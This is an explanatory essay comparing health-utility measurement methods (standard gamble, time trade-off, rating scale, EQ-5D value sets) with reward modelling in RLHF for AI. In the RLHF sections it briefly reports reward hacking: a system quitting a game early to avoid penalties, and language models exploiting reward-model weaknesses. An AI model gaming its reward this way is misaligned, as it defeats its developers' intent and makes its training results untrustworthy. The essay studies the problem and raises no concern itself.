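# What divergent health utility measures teach about specifying reward for AI

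## What do a health utility and an AI reward measure?

A health utility is a number for how good a state of health is. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead are negative. Health economists multiply these numbers by years of life to compare treatments as different as a cancer drug and a migraine pill, and public bodies use the results when choosing which treatments to pay for.

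In artificial intelligence, a reward is a number that measures how well a system has done, and training adjusts the system so that it gets a higher reward. Developers often derive the reward from human judgements. People compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one, and a second model learns to assign scores that predict their picks.

Economists have used utilities in this way since the 1960s. Their three main methods ask people what risk of death they would accept (the standard gamble), how many years of life they would give up (the time trade-off) or where a state of health belongs on a line (the rating scale). These methods give systematically different numbers for the same state of health. People who design rewards for AI also have to choose a method of asking, so the economists' experience is worth studying.

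### Utilities, years and costs

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length of life with quality of life. One QALY is a year in full health. Two years at half of full health also equal one QALY, according to *Estimating Health Benefits*, guidance from Pharmac, New Zealand's medicines-funding agency. QALYs are years multiplied by utility, so ten years at a utility of 0.6 equal 6 QALYs.

Suppose a treatment raises a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 for those ten years and costs £50,000 more than current care. The patient now has 8 QALYs instead of 6. Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

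£50,000 ÷ (8 − 6) = £25,000 per QALY

The ICER depends heavily on the 0.6. If the economists had estimated 0.7 for the untreated state, the gain would be 1 QALY and the ICER would be £50,000, even though the drug, price and patient were the same.

In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Since April 2026 NICE has judged new medicines against a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The imaginary treatment's cost per QALY is at the bottom of the new range with the first utility and well above the top with the second. According to *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE) in London, the increase was the first in 20 years, and the government announced it as part of a trade agreement with the United States. OHE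 also asked whether any evidence supported the new figures.

The threshold is a range, and committees can settle on an acceptable ICER anywhere within it, as Bean, Monteil and Hewitt note in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*. For some severe conditions, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, as its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates and expects the higher threshold range to add three to five medicines a year.

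### From a questionnaire to a utility

Patients in a clinical trial usually fill in a questionnaire rather than state a utility. The one NICE prefers for adults is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version (3L) offers three levels for each dimension, and the newer one (5L) offers five. On mobility, the choices in EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009) run from "I have no problems in walking about" to "I am unable to walk about", and the patient ticks whichever fits that day. The five answers form a five-digit profile, which in the 5L ranges from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (the worst level on every dimension). The 5L has 3,125 possible profiles and the 3L has 243.

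A value set is the table or formula that turns each profile into a utility. Its weights come from interviews with the general public and not from the patients who fill in the questionnaire. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, give the usual reason, which is that the public pays for health care through taxes and may one day need it. Their value set for England is a convenient one for seeing the arithmetic. Take a patient with the profile 23245:

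| Dimension | Answer | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 2 (slight problems) | 0.058 |
| Self-care | 3 (moderate problems) | 0.080 |
| Usual activities | 2 (slight problems) | 0.050 |
| Pain or discomfort | 4 (severe) | 0.276 |
| Anxiety or depression | 5 (extreme) | 0.289 |
| **Utility** | | **1 − 0.753 = 0.247** |

NICE never adopted this value set, because independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling. It now uses the set from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom using a form of the time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 health states, and a statistical model supplied values for the rest. Since 27 August 2026, NICE has required this set in its standard analyses for adults, replacing weights from the 1990s. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L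 in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) estimates that the switch substantially changes the ICERs of some treatments.

Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, used both five-level sets to score the questionnaires of 7,169 people from a national health survey. The overall averages were close, at 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the earlier English one. Among people who described their own health as very bad, though, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313 respectively. The worst profile, 55555, has the value −0.567 in the UK set and −0.285 in the English one, so the two sets differ most for the sickest people. The cause is hard to identify because the two studies interviewed different people at different times, using different tasks and statistical models.

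### Reward, reward models and RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a number called the reward alone determines which of its actions count as good. Someone therefore has to write a reward function, the rule that assigns this number. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable rule would be for a household robot or a car in a busy city, and such rules are hard to write. Rules that look sensible often have loopholes that let the system collect a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case they cite, a system left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

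Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with one that a model learns from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one example, a user asks who the South African president is. The rater prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change over one that names Jacob Zuma. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on average, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

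A rater's choice contains no number. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then *d* is 1 and the chance that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting scores are about 1 apart.

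The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers that no rater has seen, much as a value set covers 3,125 profiles based on interviews about 102 of them. Anyone can check the value set by hand, which is an advantage over the reward model.

(Not every reward in current use comes from human judgement. Developers also take judgements from other AI models, and for tasks such as mathematics a program can simply check whether the answer is right.)

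### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

Numbers are ordinal if only their order has meaning, like places in a race, and cardinal if the size of the gaps between them also has meaning. Adding numbers up makes sense only if they are cardinal.

Suppose three states of health have utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. One treatment moves a patient from the worst state to the middle one for a year, and another moves a patient from the middle state to the best for a year, so each gains 0.3 QALYs. If the middle state's utility were 0.8 instead, the first treatment would gain 0.5 QALYs and the second only 0.1. Both sets of utilities put the states in the same order, so someone who knew only the order would have no grounds for choosing between the treatments.

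Averages of rewards have the same weakness. Suppose an excellent answer scores 3, a middling one 2 and a poor one 0. A chatbot that always gives middling answers averages 2, and one that is excellent half the time and poor the other half averages 1.5, so training favours the steady one. Raising the excellent score to 5 leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, but the erratic chatbot now averages 2.5 and training favours it instead.

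QALYs also need a zero in the right place. Because utility multiplies years, adding 0.1 to every state except being dead would make each extra year of life worth 0.1 QALYs more, and treatments that prolong life would look better. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing important, since all the averages shift by the same amount. That is fortunate for RLHF, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

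Besides using the time trade-off, Devlin and colleagues showed the people they interviewed pairs of health states and asked which was better. Raters in RLHF answer nearly the same question. Such choices give relative values with no anchor at dead or full health. In a simplified version of the team's model, pain had a weight of 0.081 from the trade-offs and 0.412 from the choices, but the fivefold gap is meaningless because the units differ. The order of the weights can be compared, and it differed slightly. Usual activities ranked above self-care in the trade-offs (0.050 against 0.043) and below it in the choices (0.201 against 0.238). This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and reviewers later criticised how some of the trade-off interviews were conducted, although the same people answered both kinds of question in the same interview.

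The Bradley-Terry model gets cardinal scores from ordinal answers by assuming that more one-sided choices mean a larger gap in quality. That is sometimes reasonable, but raters can agree strongly about a trivial difference. If 99 of 100 raters prefer an answer to an otherwise identical one with a spelling mistake, the model scores the two answers 4.6 apart, while a serious question that splits the raters 73 to 27 produces a gap of 1.

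### The problem the two fields share

In both fields people make a judgement, specialists turn it into a number, and someone tries to maximize that number. The last step makes errors in the number harmful. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model in training may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of giving better answers, which is one reason for the penalty on drifting. In health care the pressure to raise the number acts more slowly and through people. Biz and colleagues expect that changing the weights may influence how drug companies set prices and plan strategy.

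The number also depends on how people are asked. In the English interviews, the share of states that people placed below zero varied with the interviewer, which looks like measurement error. Other differences are harder to classify as error. Value sets rest on questions about a person's own health, and OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* contrasts these with surveys that ask how the health system should allocate its resources. When surveys of the second kind asked about care at the end of life, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer life, whereas the new weights tend to favour treatments that prolong life. OHE sees no contradiction, since the questions are different. The institution still has to decide which question it meant to ask, and more careful interviewing will not settle that. There is no outside standard to settle it either, and Cheng and colleagues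 caution that a difference between value sets does not show which one is more accurate. They also cite critics who doubt that such interviews justify adding different people's values together. The same doubt applies equally to a reward model trained on the pooled choices of many raters.

The analogy between health utilities and AI rewards is therefore plausible, but it has to be tested point by point. NICE's committees can weigh other evidence against an ICER, while training applies the reward model's score automatically. A value set covers a fixed list of health profiles, while a reward model has to score any text the system produces. Most importantly, a cause of disagreement between health interviews applies to AI rewards only if it also affects how a rater compares two chatbot answers. For example, reluctance to gamble with one's own life may well distort a standard gamble, but it has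 no obvious counterpart in a choice between two answers about the president of South Africa.

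## How do the standard gamble, the time trade-off and the rating scale produce a number?

All three methods start from a written description of a health state. In *Deriving health state utilities for the numerical pain rating scale*, Dixon, Poole and colleagues (2011) gave members of the public in Cardiff descriptions like this one: a person walks and washes without difficulty and is not anxious or depressed, but has some problems with usual activities and pain of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The state lasts ten years, and then the person dies.

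Suppose that three interviewers ask a woman called Ruth about this state, each using a different method. (Ruth is imaginary, and so are her answers.)

### The standard gamble

The first interviewer tells Ruth about a treatment for the pain. If it works, she will spend the ten years in full health, and if it fails, she will die immediately and painlessly. She can also refuse it and live with the pain. Ruth would accept a treatment that always works and refuse one with a 10% chance of working. She would accept at 90% and refuse at 20%. At 80% she cannot decide, so the interviewer stops and records a utility of 0.8.

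Researchers call this way of searching ping-pong. The alternative is titration, which lowers the chance of success step by step from 100%, as *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients with melanoma* explains. With either search, Ruth only says which option she prefers, and the number comes from the odds at which her preference changes.

The standard gamble is based on rules for consistent choice between gambles that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. One rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that anyone who follows all the rules chooses as if each outcome had a utility and each gamble were worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which economists call expected utility. The theory doesn't fix the scale's zero or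 unit, so economists can set dead at 0 and full health at 1.

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, gives the derivation. Write *u* for the utility of the state, *p* for the chance of full health and V(10) for the value of ten years of life. If Ruth is indifferent between the state and the gamble, then:

u × V(10) = p × 1 × V(10) + (1 − p) × 0

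V(10) cancels, leaving u = p. The standard gamble therefore needs no assumption about whether a tenth year of life is worth as much as the first. However, it assumes that people treat probabilities as the theory says, which they often do not.

People can find it easier to think about risk than about lost time. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures in glioma in the UK* used the gamble because the seizures were short and intermittent, and the researchers thought people would find it harder to trade days of life against them.

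### The time trade-off

The second interviewer asks Ruth to choose between ten years in full health (Life A) and ten years with the pain (Life B). She chooses Life A, as anyone who understood the question should. The interviewer then varies the length of Life A. Ruth prefers Life B when Life A lasts no time, which means dying now, and also when it lasts five years. She prefers Life A when it lasts seven years. When it lasts six, she cannot choose, so her utility for life with the pain is 6/10, or 0.6.

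Dixon and colleagues gave people a printed table instead. Each line compared ten years in the state with a period of full health, which grew by half a year per line. People ticked the lines they agreed with and crossed the others, and the researchers took the midpoint between the last tick and the first cross. Someone who switched between 5.5 and 6 years would get 5.75/10, or 0.575. The 52 people who valued the state that Ruth is considering gave it a mean of 0.569. The mean for the worst pain on the scale was 0.180. Because of the midpoint rule, no state scored above 0.975, even the one without pain.

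Torrance, Thomas and Sackett developed the time trade-off (TTO) in 1972 because people had trouble with the probabilities in the standard gamble. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) reports that Fanshel and Bush had described essentially the same technique two years earlier. *A theoretical framework for TTO valuations and a taxonomy of TTO approaches* (Buckingham, Devlin and Tabberer, 2004) says that researchers wanted numbers like those from the gamble without its difficulties, and had no particular theory of utility in mind.

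The theory, which came later, shows that the division assumes the value of life in full health rises in proportion to its length. Ruth's indifference means that u × V(10) = 1 × V(6), where V(t) is the value to her of t years in full health. So *u* is V(6)/V(10), which equals 6/10 only under that assumption. If each of the first six years matters more to her than each of the last four, V(6) is more than six-tenths of V(10) and her real utility is above 0.6.

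Using the result for other periods requires a second assumption, that the value of life with the pain is also proportional to time. Buckingham and colleagues give an example in which ten years in fair health are worth six in full health, so the utility is 0.6. At that rate, five years in fair health should be worth three in full health, but they are worth four because the person minds the state less when it is brief. The standard gamble has the same problem, since its 0.8 also has to be multiplied by years to give QALYs.

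The time trade-off has many versions. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) lists 25 features of a study that may affect the values, and some of them look trivial. For instance, offering the choices in titration order gives utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than offering them in ping-pong order. Most studies use a time horizon of ten years, partly to match the British survey that valued the EQ-5D in the 1990s (*The time horizon matters*). Others use the person's own life expectancy.

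The interviewer could also reverse the trade by starting Ruth with six healthy years and asking how many years with the pain would be just as good. If she were perfectly consistent, she would say ten, and her utility would still be 0.6. In practice, Attema and colleagues report that this version generally gives much lower utilities. Buckingham and colleagues use a scheme from the economics of prices to show that there are four such versions, depending on whether health improves or worsens and on whether the change in years compensates for the change in health or is equivalent to it. Theory gives no reason to prefer the usual version to the other three.

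### The rating scale

The third interviewer hands Ruth a line 100 millimetres long and asks her to mark the state on it. In *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* the line ran from death to perfect health, so a mark at 50 millimetres meant 0.5. Other lines end at the worst imaginable health, like the one in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*. In that case a utility with dead at 0 requires a separate mark for being dead:

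utility = (mark for the state − mark for dead) / (mark for full health − mark for dead)

Ruth marks the pain at 55, dead at 10 and full health at 100. Her utility for the pain is (55 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 0.5. If she had put dead at 30 and left the other marks alone, it would have been (55 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 0.36. Her opinion of being dead therefore affects the utility of every other state she rates.

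The rating scale comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations such as loudness grow with the physical stimulus. It assumes equal intervals, so the step from 90 to 80 on the line represents the same loss of health as the step from 30 to 20. Ruth gives up nothing when she makes a mark, so the task doesn't force her to space the states that way.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson observed that the rating scale had no established theoretical foundation, and proposed one. They reasoned that people can compare changes in health as well as health states. A person can judge, for instance, that going from severe to moderate pain is a bigger improvement than going from moderate pain to none. If the person's marks on the scale reflect such judgements consistently, the distances between the marks have meaning. They also devised a test of whether people's marks do so. Even when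 they do, the utilities need not match those from a standard gamble, because a gamble also brings in a person's attitude to risk.

So Ruth's answers value her ten years with the pain at 8, 6 or 5 QALYs.

### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die than live with this pain. The lowest utility anyone in the Cardiff study gave it was −0.379. The standard gamble and the time trade-off must be modified to produce a negative number, but the rating scale can produce one if its line extends below the mark for dead.

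In a standard gamble, a person who considers a state worse than death would take the treatment even with no chance of success, as *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* describes. The interviewer can then make death the certain option and offer a gamble with a chance *p* of full health and otherwise life in the bad state. If the person is indifferent between the two, the bad state has a utility of −p/(1 − p), which is −1 when *p* is 50% and −19 when it is 95%. Rutten-van Mölken, Bakker and colleagues (1995), in *Methodological Issues of Patient Utility Measurement*, found standard gamble utilities as low as −19 for a severe state and called for more research on how to handle them.

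The older form of the time trade-off has the same difficulty. Dixon and colleagues asked people who preferred death to consider some years in full health followed by years in pain, ten in total, and compared that with dying immediately. For the person at −0.379, 2.75 healthy years just made up for 7.25 years with the pain:

2.75 × 1 + 7.25 × u = 0, so u = −0.379

As the healthy period grows, the painful one shrinks and the utility falls faster. The smallest unit in the British survey of the 1990s was three months. A person who would accept three months in a state only if they also got nine years and nine months of full health gave that state a utility of −39.

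Extreme negative values like that can dominate an average. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and a tenth at −39, the mean is −3.45. The British researchers therefore rescaled the negative values so that none fell below −1. One formula listed by Attema and colleagues divides a negative value *x* by 1 − *x*, which turns −39 into −0.975 and raises the mean to 0.35. Devlin and colleagues, in their value set for England, treated a recorded −1 as "−1 or lower". Sampson and colleagues call both solutions arbitrary and point out that they contradict each other, because one assumes that the scale stops at −1 and the other allows for lower values.

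A newer form, the lead-time trade-off, puts ten years of full health in front of the bad state. Life B is now ten healthy years followed by ten years with the pain, and Life A is some number of healthy years. Suppose someone is indifferent when Life A lasts seven years. The extra ten years with pain have made Life B worth three years less than its healthy part alone, so the utility is (7 − 10)/10, or −0.3. The lowest possible value is −1, for a person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the pain. (Lag-time versions put the healthy years afterwards.)

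The formula works for both good and bad states, but people traded away more time when the interview offered them more. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) describes an internet study with 6,222 participants in which the median time spent on a state was 17 seconds. Many answers were exactly 0, which would mean that many quite different states were all as bad as being dead.

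EuroQol, the group behind the EQ-5D, responded with the composite time trade-off. Everyone starts with the ordinary version, and only those who trade away all ten years go on to the lead-time version. Janssen and colleagues tried it in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, who each valued ten states. Mean values ranged from 0.946 for a state with slight walking problems to −0.104 for the worst state, and the median time per state was 68 seconds. Although 95% found the task easy to understand, 60% found it hard to say exactly where the two lives were equal. The composite version became the core of EuroQol's standard protocol for valuing the five-level EQ-5D.

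It still uses different questions for values above and below zero, and the lead-time formula assumes that ten good years beforehand do not change how bad the pain is. For severe states, the Rotterdam answers clustered at −1, which suggests that some people would have gone lower if the task had let them.

A single utility also cannot describe a person who would accept a year of severe pain rather than die but would prefer death to ten years of it. In *The Better than Dead Method*, van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014) tested a method meant to address this by comparing a state with being dead at several durations, so that the state's value can depend on how long it lasts.

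### Person trade-offs and discrete choices

Two other methods appear often in this literature. A person trade-off asks about other people's health. Ruth might choose between a programme that saves 100 people from death and one that cures a larger number of the pain, with everyone living equally long afterwards. If she finds the programmes equally good when the second cures 250 people, then 100 × 1 = 250 × (1 − u), and *u* is 0.6. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues note that person trade-offs and time trade-offs give different values, which some researchers attribute to people's views about fairness. A discrete choice experiment, which Devlin and colleagues used alongside their trade-offs, asks only which of two states is better, so the resulting values have no natural zero. Sampson and colleagues explain that researchers can set one by adding a length of life to each description, including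 being dead as an option, or borrowing values from a time trade-off. Including being dead works poorly for people who would choose any kind of life over death, because their choices show that every state is better than dead but not by how much. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *Anchoring Latent Scale Values for the EQ-5D-Y at 0 = Dead*, compared ways of fixing the zero for the children's EQ-5D. The value of the worst state tended to be negative when people imagined an adult in it and closer to 0 when they imagined a child.

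### Does "dead" have to be zero?

Economists agree that dead people accumulate no QALYs. They disagree about whether the interviews have to ask people to value being dead.

*The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) gives the main argument for setting the utility of being dead at zero. A life that lasts no time is the same whether it would have been healthy or ill, so all health states must be equally good at a duration of zero. If people facing an uncertain lifespan also care only about its average length, the value of a life must equal utility times years. Plotted against years, the value of each state is then a straight line from a shared starting point. The line slopes upwards for states better than dead, slopes downwards for states worse than dead, and is flat for a state exactly as bad as being dead. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier reached a similar conclusion in 2018.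 According to a summary by their university hospital, Radboudumc (2018), multiplying utility by years requires one state whose duration makes no difference, and only being dead qualifies.

Sampson and colleagues accept that the dead have zero QALYs but deny that this tells us anything about quality of life, since a dead person has none to measure. They trace the convention of scoring being dead as zero to the 1972 work of Torrance and his co-authors, who described the choice as arbitrary and convenient. They argue that evaluations of treatments use differences between QALY totals, and that these differences do not depend on where the zero is. They also think the convention damages the data. Attitudes to euthanasia affect people's answers, and in one study over 40% of participants had not realized that a ten-year time trade-off shortened their life expectancy. In a review they cite, 36 of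 66 valuation studies excluded some answers because of how people had treated being dead. Schneider (2020) likewise finds no sound theoretical basis for the convention.

The argument about differences works for treatments that improve health without prolonging life. It fails for treatments that prolong life, because moving the zero changes what an extra year is worth relative to an improvement in health. The worst profile in the UK value set is −0.567, and one alternative Sampson and colleagues consider is to move the zero down to the worst profile. A state at 0.6 would then rise to 0.74. On the original scale, an extra year in that state is worth 1.5 times as much as raising someone from that state to full health for a year. On the new scale, it is worth 2.9 times as much. Sampson and colleagues acknowledge that a new anchor would affect cost-effectiveness analysis. Even if researchers can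 keep the word "dead" out of interviews, they still have to decide how a year of life compares with an improvement in health.

*Happy with Your Capabilities?* values answers to ICECAP, a family of questionnaires about what people are able to do and be, on a scale whose zero is the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Nobody knows where being dead would fall on that scale, so the scale cannot be used to work out how much an extra year of life is worth.

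A more promising suggestion, from Sampson and colleagues, is to put the zero at "a state as bad as being dead". This keeps the meaning of zero without asking anyone to rate death. In two small studies with rating scales, it produced values similar to the usual ones. It also produced more usable answers, because many people refuse to rate being dead.

*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out that even if zero is right for each person, it may not mean the same thing for everyone, which is a problem when utilities are averaged. Ruth may feel that she has far more to lose by dying than her neighbour does, but both of their scales run from 0 to 1, and averaging their utilities treats that distance as the same for both.

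## How far apart are their answers?

Ruth's utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 are made up, but they follow the usual order. When researchers use several methods with the same people, the standard gamble tends to give the highest values and the rating scale the lowest. The gaps between methods range from a few hundredths to several tenths, and some studies find a different order.

### The usual order

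An early comparison, *Social preferences for health states* (Torrance, 1976), used three methods to value ten health states with several samples of the general public. Read, Quinn and Berwick (1984) asked 67 physicians to value life with no angina, moderate angina and severe angina. The standard gamble gave the highest values, followed by the time trade-off and then a rating scale. The physicians had just attended a lecture and workshop on utility theory, so they probably understood the tasks better than most people would.

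Read and colleagues also warned against relying on correlations, which some earlier studies had used. If one method always gave values 0.2 below another, the correlation between them would be perfect.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale*, tested which method best predicts how people rank whole lives. An early version of the paper, in Bleichrodt's thesis, *Applications of utility theory in the economic evaluation of health care* (1996), gives the details. In the study, 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam valued a health state in which a person has frequent moderate to severe pain, cannot do some tasks at home or work, and has to give up many leisure activities. The mean utility was 0.67 with the standard gamble, 0.58 with the time trade-off and 0.41 with the rating scale.

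The students then ranked seven possible lives, including 20 years in this state and 12 years in full health. The 20 years are worth 13.4 QALYs at a utility of 0.67, which is better than 12 healthy years. They are worth only 11.6 QALYs at 0.58 and 8.1 at 0.41, so the healthy life is better at those utilities. Bleichrodt compared each student's ranking with the rankings that the student's three utilities implied. The average correlation was 0.84 for the time trade-off, 0.75 for the rating scale and 0.73 for the standard gamble, where 1 would be a perfect match. The time trade-off may have had an advantage because people compare healthy years with years of illness, without any risk, both in that method and in the ranking task.

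Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997), in *The comparability and reliability of five health-state valuation methods*, had 104 Dutch students, most of them studying medicine, value 13 states from the three-level EQ-5D. All the scales ran from the worst imaginable health to the best, and even the gamble ended in the worst imaginable health instead of death. The values are therefore comparable with each other but are not utilities with dead at 0. These are the means for five of the states:

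| Health state | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with self-care (12111) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Some pain and some anxiety (11122) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Severe problems with mobility, some with self-care and usual activities (32211) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Severe problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities, some pain (33321) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
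| Severe problems on four dimensions, some anxiety (33332) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The standard gamble gave higher values than the time trade-off for all 13 states, but only by 0.04 on average. The rating scale values were another 0.25 lower. The students completed the rating scale ten days before the other two methods, which they did in a single session. Doing those two together may have brought their values closer.

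The rating scale produced the fewest contradictions, even though its values were so different from those of the other methods. Some pairs of health states differed by only one level on one dimension, so one state was plainly worse. Students still gave the worse state the higher value 12.5% of the time with the rating scale, 17.8% with the time trade-off and 21.6% with the standard gamble.

Krabbe and colleagues tried two more methods with less success. In the first, students said how much of a monthly student budget they would give up to be healthy again. The error rate for the same pairs was 50.5%, no better than guessing. In the second, students chose the better of two states, and the researchers inferred the distances between states from how often students preferred each one, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. Thirteen states make 78 pairs, but to save time the researchers left out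 the 43 in which one state was better by definition. Small changes in the data greatly changed the scale they calculated from the remaining 35. Filling the gaps with the expected answers did not help, and they reported no values from this method.

### Smaller gaps and exceptions

A recent comparison found that the standard gamble gave higher mean utilities than the time trade-off, as usual, but the differences were very small. Lipman and Pachur, in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, recruited 167 people in the United Kingdom to value four conditions online. Mean utilities with the standard gamble and the time trade-off were 0.80 and 0.78 for diabetes, 0.72 and 0.68 for using a wheelchair, 0.66 and 0.61 for arthritis, and 0.56 and 0.51 for depression. The medians were identical for diabetes and the wheelchair. The choices came in random order, whereas most interviews use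 each answer to select the next question, so the result may not hold in ordinary interviews.

The position of the rating scale is less certain. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, combined 27 studies in which the same people used a rating scale and at least one of the other two methods. Rating-scale values were clearly lower than standard gamble values, with a standardized difference of −0.23. Against the time trade-off the difference was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. (These figures are not utilities. They are the average difference between two methods divided by how much that difference varies from person to person.)

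An average difference near zero can result from large gaps in opposite directions. Of the 27 studies, the Dutch student experiment found rating-scale values far below time trade-off values, and others found the reverse. Doctor and colleagues argue that rating-scale errors depend on which other states people see at the same time, so the errors should largely cancel over many studies. They acknowledge that the scale may also have an unidentified constant bias, which averaging would not remove. Only seven of the studies used all three methods.

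The students in Stockholm and Rotterdam show how much a state's rating can depend on the other states presented with it. In a companion paper, *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations* (1997), Bleichrodt and Johannesson report giving two groups the same four states plus two that differed between the groups. One of the shared states, with frequent mild to moderate pain, had a mean rating of 0.62 in the group that preferred it to two of the other states and 0.71 in the group that preferred it to three. With the standard gamble, both groups put it at 0.85 or above. The gap between the methods was therefore well over 0.2 in the first group and about 0.14 in the second.

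### Equal averages, different people

*Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed 12 studies that compared the time trade-off with other measures person by person. Across the eight comparisons with a standard gamble or a rating scale, the pooled difference was only −0.01. That figure combines two kinds of comparison that tend to point in opposite directions. In five of the six comparisons with the standard gamble, the time trade-off was lower, by up to 0.06. The exception was Li and colleagues' (2014) study of 442 Chinese patients with short sight, where the time trade-off averaged 0.96 and the gamble 0.93. Of the two comparisons with a rating scale, one found the time trade-off 0.18 higher and the other found almost no difference.

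Two methods can give the same average even when individual patients answer them differently. Dou and colleagues (2024) studied 477 Chinese patients having laser surgery for short sight, and both the time trade-off and the standard gamble averaged 0.95. Agreement between the patients' two sets of answers was 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because nearly everyone answered close to 1, and agreement is hard to detect when patients vary so little. Still, one patient's two answers could easily differ by 0.2.

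Katanyoo and colleagues (2021) found larger differences between methods in 194 Thai patients with cervical cancer. The time trade-off averaged 0.80 and the rating scale 0.81, but the range that should contain 95% of individual differences ran from −0.52 to 0.51. A patient could plausibly have a utility of 0.9 by one method and 0.4 by the other. Errors that cancel out in a large sample don't affect its average, but they matter a great deal to a doctor who wants to know what one patient prefers.

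The Dutch students' answers had a similar pattern. Across the 13 states, mean values from the rating scale and the standard gamble correlated at 0.96, because students as a group agreed about which states were worse. But for a given state, the correlation between individual students' answers on the two methods averaged 0.22, so a student's answer in the gamble was a poor guide to where the same student would put that state on the rating scale. The average correlation between individual answers in the gamble and the time trade-off was 0.69.

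### Converting one method's values into another's

If the gaps were regular, the choice of method would matter less, since economists could convert the values. Torrance's averages suggested a curve for doing this:

rating scale = 1 − (1 − time trade-off)^*a*

Krabbe and colleagues found that a curve of this form fitted their averages very well, but with *a* at 0.42 rather than Torrance's 0.62. A time trade-off utility of 0.73 corresponds to a rating of 0.42 on Krabbe's curve and 0.56 on Torrance's. Bleichrodt and Johannesson tried a similar formula on individual students' answers, using the standard gamble instead of the time trade-off, and found no stable relationship.

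Salomon and Murray (2004), in *A multi-method approach to measuring health-state valuations*, asked people to value a range of health states with a rating scale, a time trade-off, a standard gamble and a person trade-off. Their model assumed that each state has one underlying value, which each method distorts in its own way, for instance through people's attitudes to risk or to the distant future. The model could account for the answers to all four methods with a single set of values. This is encouraging, but a model with several adjustable distortions has a good chance of fitting four sets of answers even if people have no single underlying value.

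### Asking people about their answers

Robinson, Dolan and Williams (1997), in *Valuing health states using VAS and TTO*, went back to 43 people who had used both a rating scale and the time trade-off in a large national survey. They wanted to know why some people had rated a health state above being dead on the scale and then, in the time trade-off, preferred dying to living in it.

Many of the 43 had not intended their mark on the scale to mean that they would choose ten years in the state over immediate death. One important reason was that they had ignored how long the state would last. Some people would accept a bad state for a short time but not for ten years, so both answers may be sincere.

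The interviews also explained some answers at the healthy end. Some people had marked a state below full health but would not give up any time to avoid it, which gives a time trade-off utility of 1, or no loss of health. They appeared to have a "threshold of tolerability", meaning a state had to be bad enough before they would consider shortening their lives at all. For example, someone might mark mild back pain at 0.9 and still refuse to give up a month of life to avoid it.

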